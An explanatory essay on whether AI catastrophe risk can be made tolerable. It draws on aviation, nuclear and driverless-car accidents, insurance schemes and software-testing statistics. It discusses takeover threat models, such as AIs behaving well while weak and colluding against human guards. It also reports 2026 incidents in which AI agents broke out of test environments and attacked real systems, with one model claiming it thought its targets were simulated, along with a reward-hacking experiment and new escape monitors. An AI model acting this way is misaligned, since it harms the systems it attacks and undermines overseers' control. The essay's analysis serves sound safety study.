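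In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that there could be a first critical try but doesn't find this alarming in itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since they wouldn't get another chance if the water were poisoned. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Having only one attempt makes a mistake more serious, but it makes a mistake more likely only if people also lack good ways to prepare.

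People sometimes succeed at something complex and dangerous the first time. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which engineers prepared for in safer settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The dispute about AI is therefore mostly about whether weaker systems are similar enough to superintelligence to provide useful practice.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI's behaviour while it is weak is a poor guide to its behaviour once it could take over, because the two situations are too different. You can't find out whether someone will be honest with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because an intelligent thief would return the ten and wait. A weak AI that hoped to take over would likewise have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. If it could reason this way, its good behaviour in tests would be little evidence of what it would do later.

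Other researchers are more hopeful. In passages that readers quoted beneath Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected experiments and trial and error to teach developers a lot about controlling AI, and Sam Marks suggested that systems might try to deceive people before they were any good at it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports Marks's suggestion, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved badly while they were still weak enough to get caught. It also shows the limits of trial and error, since OpenAI had already had two warnings from similar incidents.

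Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems but denies that they will learn enough. His historical examples can't settle whether they will. As one reader objected, the examples show that controlling superintelligence could be extremely hard, a much weaker claim than his view that the attempt will almost certainly fail. NASA has also flown many successful missions, so its failures alone don't give a failure rate for new spacecraft, let alone for AI.

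*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book finds their central thesis unproven because they have not settled how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The review's three objections concern how likely an irrecoverable failure is and give no reason to tolerate one.

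Carlsmith adds that the attempt might turn out to be safe however people went about it, for example because training doesn't produce systems that hide their goals. But developers who didn't know this in advance would still have taken an unacceptable gamble, like someone who drives blindfolded down a street that happens to be empty.

### Could a failure be partial or gradual?

Yampolskiy's claim that control is all or nothing is the weakest part of his argument. An AI might cheat on its work, steal some money or copy itself to a few outside servers without going on to take over the world. People might then shut it down and repair the damage. Yampolskiy himself wrote that a single failure *may* be irrecoverable, which allows that people could recover from some failures.

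How many failures people can accept depends on what share of them would be irrecoverable. Suppose people will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irrecoverable failure over some period, and that one loss of control in 100 is irrecoverable. They could then accept a 10% chance of losing control in that period. If half of all such losses were irrecoverable, they could accept only a 0.2% chance. That share would probably rise with capability, because a more capable system would be harder to shut down.

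Yudkowsky replies that minor failures don't make the whole project any less of a one-off. A French soldier could lose a skirmish in 1940 without losing the war, but France still had only one chance to get its defences right. It had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, and expected any German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week. The Germans got through faster, and France fell without a second chance to extend the forts.

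The German divisions also arrived one after another, so a gradual failure can still be irrecoverable if it moves faster than people can respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a much slower version, in which people gradually lose meaningful control over their affairs until they can't get it back. It also argues that anyone who predicts such an outcome should describe a credible path to a permanent end point and account for safeguards, surviving people and institutions, and opportunities to rebuild. Yampolskiy's paper relies on the general claim that a superintelligence would be too powerful and unpredictable to contain, without describing such a path.

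AI systems might also keep one another in check. Carlsmith defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans. He describes four ways AI could gain it, and they call for different precautions.

| How AI could disempower people | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One system could do it alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
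| Several systems could do it by working together | Stop them from coordinating, and rely less on AI systems as guards |
| Many systems could do it by seizing power separately within a short time | Very hard to prevent, because they need not communicate |
| Many systems could do it by seizing power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI system is ever in a position to take over alone. But people may need other powerful AI systems to stop one from taking over. Companies might use superintelligent guards to defend themselves against a superintelligent hacker, for example, and the guards would then hold more and more of the power. If the guards joined the hacker, people might be unable to stop them.

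Guards that are copies of one model would help much less, because they could share a flaw. Suppose each of three guards has a 10% chance of joining an attempted takeover. The chance that all three join is 0.1% if they choose independently, but perhaps 10% if they are copies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same weakness in today's AI, where many applications share an underlying model and can make related errors.

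Systems with different flaws might still act at the same time. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could give many of them an opening at once, or that one system's rebellion could prompt others to join in the hope of sharing the gains. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent systems would be able to negotiate a deal among themselves that left humanity out. They would have no reason to protect an orderly society for people's sake if they could all do better without it.

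That reply assumes that none of the systems cares enough about people to refuse the deal, and that the systems can communicate freely and trust one another's promises. People could make communication and trust harder, and they could use defences that have no goals of their own, such as software whose behaviour they can verify. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against systems somewhat more intelligent than people, but he is much less confident that it would work against highly superintelligent ones.

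It may be possible to catch some failures early, and several different safeguards can make an irrecoverable failure less likely than any one of them could. Yudkowsky is right that if the whole set of safeguards failed, nobody would get to try another. But that is true whether the chance of failure is 50% or one in a billion, and only a 50% chance is obviously intolerable.

### Does the chance have to be zero?

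A rule that the chance of an irrecoverable failure must be zero would forbid almost everything. Carlsmith imagines a small science experiment near a supervolcano. Nobody could rule out that it would set off an eruption that ended humanity, but few people would object if there were good evidence that this was extremely unlikely. Nobody could give an absolute guarantee for a narrow AI either. A model that designs proteins might help someone create a deadly disease, so the rule would also ban the narrow tools that Yampolskiy recommends.

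Regulators don't demand zero risk even for buildings full of people who can't easily leave. Zamalloa-Chion cites the American design target for hospitals, which allows about a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a sudden failure that spreads through the building. He thinks we should tolerate far less risk of everyone dying than of a skyscraper collapsing, but he asks only that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable.

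Taleb and colleagues answer the objection by limiting their rule to irreversible harm that could spread worldwide. They would leave ordinary risks to cost-benefit analysis. They also treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations every day for three billion years. By these criteria, the rule would allow the release of a better autocorrect but very probably forbid building a superintelligence.

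The hard part is deciding which technologies to forbid. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in the forbidden group and treated nuclear energy as a more limited and better understood risk. Many people would do the reverse. Their rule also excludes risks too small or too far-fetched to count as genuine, so they are using a threshold above zero, though they don't say what it is.

Legislators have a similar problem when they try to ban superintelligence without banning useful AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the bill's sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. In 2016, Yampolskiy had described separating narrow AI projects from those that might lead to general AI as an open problem. A better definition could fix such a bill, however, and a ban on one kind of system doesn't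 require proof that every other kind is perfectly safe.

Yampolskiy also conceded in 2016 that "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system". He treated this as a defeat, although every bridge and aircraft is also only probabilistically safe. His statement does not specify how probable safety would have to be. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction can still agree with him that nobody should build superintelligence now, if they think the actual chance is near 5%. The two would disagree in practice only if developers could make the chance very low and give good reasons to believe they had done so.

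### Compton's three in a million

The physicist Arthur Compton is often cited for setting a numerical limit on the acceptable risk of catastrophe. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, some scientists feared that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen in the air fuse. If the reaction sustained itself, it could spread through the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. According to an engineer writing for MIRI, Compton decided before seeing the calculations that if the chance of this was higher than three in a million, he would leave the project and risk letting the Nazis build the bomb first.

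Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, soon concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 Los Alamos report, the year after the first test. They found that heated air would always lose energy as radiation faster than nitrogen reactions could supply it, so the burning would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental basis.

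The figure of three in a million has much weaker support than the physics. It comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the first test, after interviewing Compton. In his memoir, published three years before the article, Compton recalled a stricter condition with no number in it, that nobody must ever make a bomb unless the scientists firmly concluded that it could not make the air or the sea explode. Bethe later denied that there had been any such probability to estimate.

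The story is therefore poor evidence that the Manhattan Project worked to a numerical limit on the risk of extinction, but better evidence that scientists thought they had to investigate such a risk before going ahead, even during a war. Compton's two versions also reflect the two standards in the AI debate, since a one-in-a-million chance would have met the limit in the article but perhaps not the condition in the memoir.

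Even if a calculation puts the chance of failure at zero, some risk remains because the calculation may be wrong. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

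A mistake on that scale shows why a limit of three in a million is so hard to meet, though it doesn't mean the atmosphere was ever close to igniting. Suppose one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious error, and the true chance of disaster in those cases averages 1%. Errors alone would then add a risk of 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit.

The physicists had a theory from which they could calculate whether the reaction would spread, but nobody has an equivalent theory for predicting what a superintelligence would do. The engineer writing for MIRI very roughly expects an international ban on superintelligence to cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research to cut it by another factor of 10. If the risk started at 5%, both measures together would reduce it to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. Even the lower figure is about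 17 times Compton's limit, and the engineer doubts that people can reach that limit.

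## Is a serious failure tolerable if people survive it and learn from it?

Airline crashes have killed tens of thousands of people, yet flying became far safer, partly because investigators worked out why planes crashed. Other technologies had less chance to improve this way, because companies or regulators stopped them after an accident that killed one person or nobody. A serious failure may be tolerable if people find its cause, fix it everywhere and compensate the victims. AI companies made real repairs after their models' break-ins in 2026, but it is unclear who could pay for a large AI disaster.

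### How aviation learns from accidents

US airlines must report an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately. The NTSB is independent of the regulator, the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the airline and the manufacturer. It looks for the cause and leaves damages to the courts, which cannot use its conclusions as evidence. Pilots and mechanics can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, so it hears about near misses that nobody else noticed.

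The FAA can then order a repair on every aircraft of the same type. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in mid-air, but nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that model until airlines could inspect them. Within five weeks, investigators reported that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place appeared to have been missing since the aircraft left the factory.

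Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), calculated how often passengers died on commercial flights worldwide.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. Investigations explain only part of that fall, because better engines, navigation and weather forecasts also helped.

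Progress is less obvious over shorter periods. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. That was better than 1.42 in 2024 but slightly worse than the five-year average of 1.27. Eight of the accidents killed 394 people, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. The article also reports IATA's concern that late investigations are holding back improvements.

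The aviation industry has also failed to learn from a crash in time to prevent another. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Regulators grounded the model only after a second one crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

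A technology's failures can kill many people even when engineers learn from them. Suppose a technology has 20 hidden flaws, and each causes one accident before engineers fix it. If each accident kills 100 people, 2,000 people die before all the flaws are fixed. If only half of the attempted fixes work, each flaw causes two accidents on average and the number of deaths doubles. If each accident kills a million people, just five flaws would kill five million, even if every fix worked the first time. For AI, the total number of flaws could also keep growing, because developers keep releasing new models that may have new ones.

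### Why one accident can end a programme

Companies and regulators have responded very differently to accidents with nuclear reactors and driverless cars.

| Accident | Direct harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor, Pennsylvania, 28 March 1979 | No immediate deaths | Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors, and the NRC approved no new construction until 2012 |
| Uber test car, Arizona, 18 March 2018 | One pedestrian killed | Uber stopped self-driving tests on public roads for nine months and agreed to sell the programme in December 2020 |
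| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | One pedestrian severely injured | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo robotaxis, California freeways, November 2026 | No injuries | California barred them from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

The number of deaths doesn't explain these responses. Airlines survived crashes that killed hundreds of people, while the accident at Three Mile Island killed no one at the time but became a turning point for the nuclear power industry.

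At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening, so they cut back the cooling water and about half of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. Nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. After the meltdown, the industry set up an institute to share lessons from incidents like these and inspect plants.

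Utilities therefore learned to run reactors more safely but lost interest in building new ones. The accident was only part of the reason, because orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected. People were more willing to keep reactors they had already invested in than to order more. Utilities still finished many they had started, and the number operating in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

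Uber had much less to lose by stopping, since its cars were still in testing and few people relied on them. The death was also strong evidence against the cars. They had driven about 3 million miles in self-driving mode, and roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles on American roads. If the cars had been as safe as ordinary traffic, the chance of any death by then would have been only about 3.5%. The result looks worse given that a backup driver was supposed to prevent crashes. One death can be strong evidence about a technology with a short record, but it would be much weaker evidence about Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver.

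Cruise's downfall had more to do with trust. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company had fixed the software within weeks, but regulators also need to be able to trust what a company tells them about future crashes.

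Waymo's fixes didn't stop its cars from repeating the same mistake. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company first paused freeway rides in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began running on freeways again in late July. In between, it issued a recall for the same problem, as described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 5 November, three cars entered another closure on US Route 101. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

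Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November because earlier corrective measures had not stopped the incursions. Before it lifts the restriction, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

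Waymo then issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software to address it. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the other, which concerned closed freeway lanes. Federal investigators were also asking whether an earlier update had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. Most of those violations came after the update.

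Waymo can update all its cars remotely, but this helps only if the update works. It could also switch off the part of its service that failed while its cars kept driving on city streets, where the DMV hadn't found the same danger. Cruise and Uber couldn't do this because their cars had hit pedestrians, which is a danger on almost any street.

### Would a limited AI disaster be a useful warning?

Some people think a limited AI disaster would do good by frightening governments into acting before a worse one. Other disasters have had this effect. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress passed a much stricter drug law in 1962.

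*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) makes a related argument with the story of a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she could die from a fall that would otherwise have only bruised her. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail and does more damage the more powerful it is, safety measures that only delay the failure could make it worse.

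The argument depends heavily on how likely the safeguard is to prevent failure altogether. Suppose a fall from four feet does one unit of harm and a fall from 40 feet does 100. Chalk then reduces the climber's expected harm only if it gives her more than a 99% chance of never falling. Below that, she is better off with the early fall, unless reaching the top is worth something to her. So the argument could still apply to safeguards that are good but not excellent.

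But a small fall helps only if the climber then gives up or learns to climb better. If she climbs again without improving, she may still fall from 40 feet.

Yampolskiy expects superintelligence to fail, but in *Against Purposeful Artificial Intelligence Failures* he argues against causing smaller failures on purpose. He has compared AI accidents to vaccines, because people who survive a mild one may conclude that the problem was manageable, carry on, and fear the next one less. His collection of AI failures going back to 1959 fits this view, as developers kept building more capable systems throughout. Three Mile Island is a counterexample, because people survived the accident but became more afraid of nuclear power.

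Anyone who staged an accident would also harm people who never agreed to it, and might not be able to keep it small. If the public found out, they would have good reason to distrust the next warning, even a genuine one. These objections don't apply to learning from accidents that nobody staged.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the similar incidents that followed give some evidence of how people respond to a mild AI accident. An advocacy group called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

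Anthropic learned from OpenAI's failure. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests, where it found break-ins it had missed, and it urged other developers to search theirs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped some riskier training for several weeks. It had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment.

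Anthropic added a monitor that blocks a model's escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and state in the instructions what the model may not touch. OpenAI published its own account in late August with plans to tighten security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

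The incidents did not prompt everything Anthropic did that year. In April, it had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But in that effort it overlooked tests run by outside partners, where Claude broke into real systems.

The cause was harder to find than missing bolts. Anthropic at first accepted Claude's claim that it believed its targets were simulated. Researchers then restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they were given. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless, but found no single root cause.

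To study how the break-ins might have happened, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model without this training behaved much better. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real break-ins. Because the cause is still unknown, Anthropic can contain the behaviour more easily than it can eliminate it.

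Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to records and staff. That is a big step towards aviation's system, although the NTSB wouldn't have needed the company's agreement. Speed is also a problem. One of the break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when it already had several newer models. An airliner stays in service for decades, so even a slow investigation can protect its future passengers.

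Governments moved more slowly than the companies. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill in Congress would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI research.

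On balance, this looks more like Yampolskiy's vaccine than a turning point. Anthropic resumed its hacking tests about a month after it disclosed the break-ins, and development continued. But these incidents hurt nobody, so they are weak evidence of what people would do after an AI accident that killed thousands.

A convincing demonstration of a model's capabilities can also serve as a warning, without anyone being harmed. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) recount that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threat, and other AI companies tightened restrictions on their own models.

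### Can anyone pay the victims?

Learning from a disaster protects people in the future but doesn't help those already harmed. Liability law can make the developer compensate them, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to prevent the harm. Some AI companies were already facing lawsuits over loss of control in November 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

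Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but shareholders would lose money by paying for it. If the damage occurred, victims would also go mostly uncompensated.

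Insurance can make more money available. It can also reduce the risk, because an insurer saves money whenever its customer avoids an accident. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of car insurers that offer safety training and monitor how people drive. Governments can also require cover. US nuclear reactor operators, for example, must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid out about $71 million, including legal costs.

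EconoFact relays a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't get as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits, and that some AI companies had considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers lack reliable records of AI losses to base prices on. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, to provide those records.

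Insurers can't use a database of past incidents to price cover for a disaster that has never happened. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors want the US government to copy the method it uses for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme that requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. Insurers pay the first part of a large loss, and the government pays most of the rest. If total losses stay below limits set in law, the government must recover some or all of its money through surcharges on later premiums.

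Each year, the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate property damage, disability claims and wider economic losses, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. All but small insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

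Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, with scenarios such as a financial meltdown or the collapse of vital infrastructure. They argue that writing the scenarios would itself help people think of countermeasures. Existing war games about AI don't produce systematic estimates of total losses, but insurers routinely make such estimates and have the staff to do it. Carpenter and colleagues expect the work to calm exaggerated fears as well as identify real dangers.

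The exercise estimates severity, because it tells insurers to assume the attack has happened. To set a premium, they would also need to know how likely it is. An AI disaster that cost $200 billion would add $200 million a year to the fair price of cover if its annual chance were 1 in 1,000, but $20 billion if it were 1 in 10. Asking more insurers about the damage wouldn't show which probability is right.

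Losses can also exceed the terrorism programme's limit of $100 billion in insured losses a year. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be global or set off further disasters, and that an exercise on that scale might be very different from the present one. They still think it worth trying, since many people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001. But insurers can pay for a ruined port because the rest of the economy still works, and they couldn't do that if banks and businesses were failing everywhere at once.

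Other proposals would make developers pay more before anything goes wrong. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published by AI Frontiers, suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Developers with weaker safety practices would pay higher interest. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers for each large training run according to its estimated risk.

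None of these schemes can compensate anyone for human extinction. The price of a catastrophe bond would also exclude that risk, since investors would die whether or not they had bought the bond, and so have no reason to demand extra interest for it. Trout's fee could still discourage a developer from taking the risk, because the developer would owe it for the training run itself.

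## Can a very low failure rate be shown by testing?

A system that passes 3,000 tests in a row probably fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing that it probably fails less than once in a billion uses would take three billion passes in a row. Engineers faced this problem with flight software in the 1990s and concluded that testing could not solve it. Developers can get more out of a limited number of tests by extrapolating from the results, combining several safeguards or using mathematical proofs, but each method relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

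### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n trials produce no failures, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

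Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial had a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time to check them at a minute each |
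|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | About 28 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 28,000 working years |

A much shorter test is easy to pass, since a system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. One failure in a test of n trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers need nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

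Three billion trials is feasible for a chatbot. ChatGPT's users sent that many messages in little more than a day in mid-2025. But a developer that collects its evidence this way has already released the system, which is sensible only if the public can tolerate the failures. The developer also has to notice the failures. If its checks catch half of them, n trials with no detected failures support only an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate.

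### Flight software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer to aviation's standards. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer.

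Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the test short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli looked at six programs from an earlier experiment, in which researchers had removed bugs one at a time and measured the failure rate after each repair. One program went from failing on almost every input to failing on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

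Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by considering an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is and watches it run for t hours without a failure. By their calculation, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without one.

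An observer who has good reasons to trust the program before testing can be more confident, but at these levels nearly all of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to believe that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only 1,000, must more or less believe it before the test begins.

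They also cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers would almost never find such a fault, and a single one hardly matters. But a system with 5,000 of them would fail about once a year.

Some systems are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could check the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months if a program receives only one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to run. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. AI agents are among the harder systems to test because a single task may take hours. A developer running 10,000 copies of an agent at once could finish three million four-hour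 tasks in 50 days, but three billion would take 137 years.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate far more tests. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had moved the limits but thought their basic message still held. Once testers can run enough trials, the main doubts are whether the simulation matches real use and whether the software that checks the results can recognise a wrong one. They also complained that requirements had become stricter without matching progress in ways to verify them. The designers of a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the equivalent requirement 20 years earlier.

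### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known example of the rule of three in AI. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers, who were then involved in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
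|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release.

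Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, more than any distance in the injury column, and it found a gap of about 80%, compared with the 20% assumed in the calculation. For injuries, the number of miles needed is no longer a problem, at least on the kinds of streets where Waymo drives.

Waymo's mileage is still just short of the table's smallest figure for deaths. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 5% chance of being involved in none by luck, and about a 21% chance of being involved in at most one. Waymo drove roughly 220 million of its miles in the 18 months after the end of 2024. At that pace, the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would take about 75 years, though a large improvement would show up much sooner.

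Waymo's record also doesn't refute the argument about testing before release, because Waymo drove most of this distance while carrying paying passengers. Regulators let it start on weaker evidence and monitored the results. They could do that because a faulty driverless car kills a few people at a time, and someone can take it off the road.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test can show how likely a system is to fail, even when it doesn't fail during the test. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request once but give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened.

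They first measure, for each test query, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. The worst queries matter most, and they get worse in a regular way as the number of queries grows. An invented example shows the pattern:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
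| 1 million | About 1 in 3 |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros. A developer who ran only 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful answers, but could predict from the first two rows that one query in a million would produce one about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). This pattern then becomes a straight line when they plot the score against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to make the forecast. Because the forecast depends on only ten queries, an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate.

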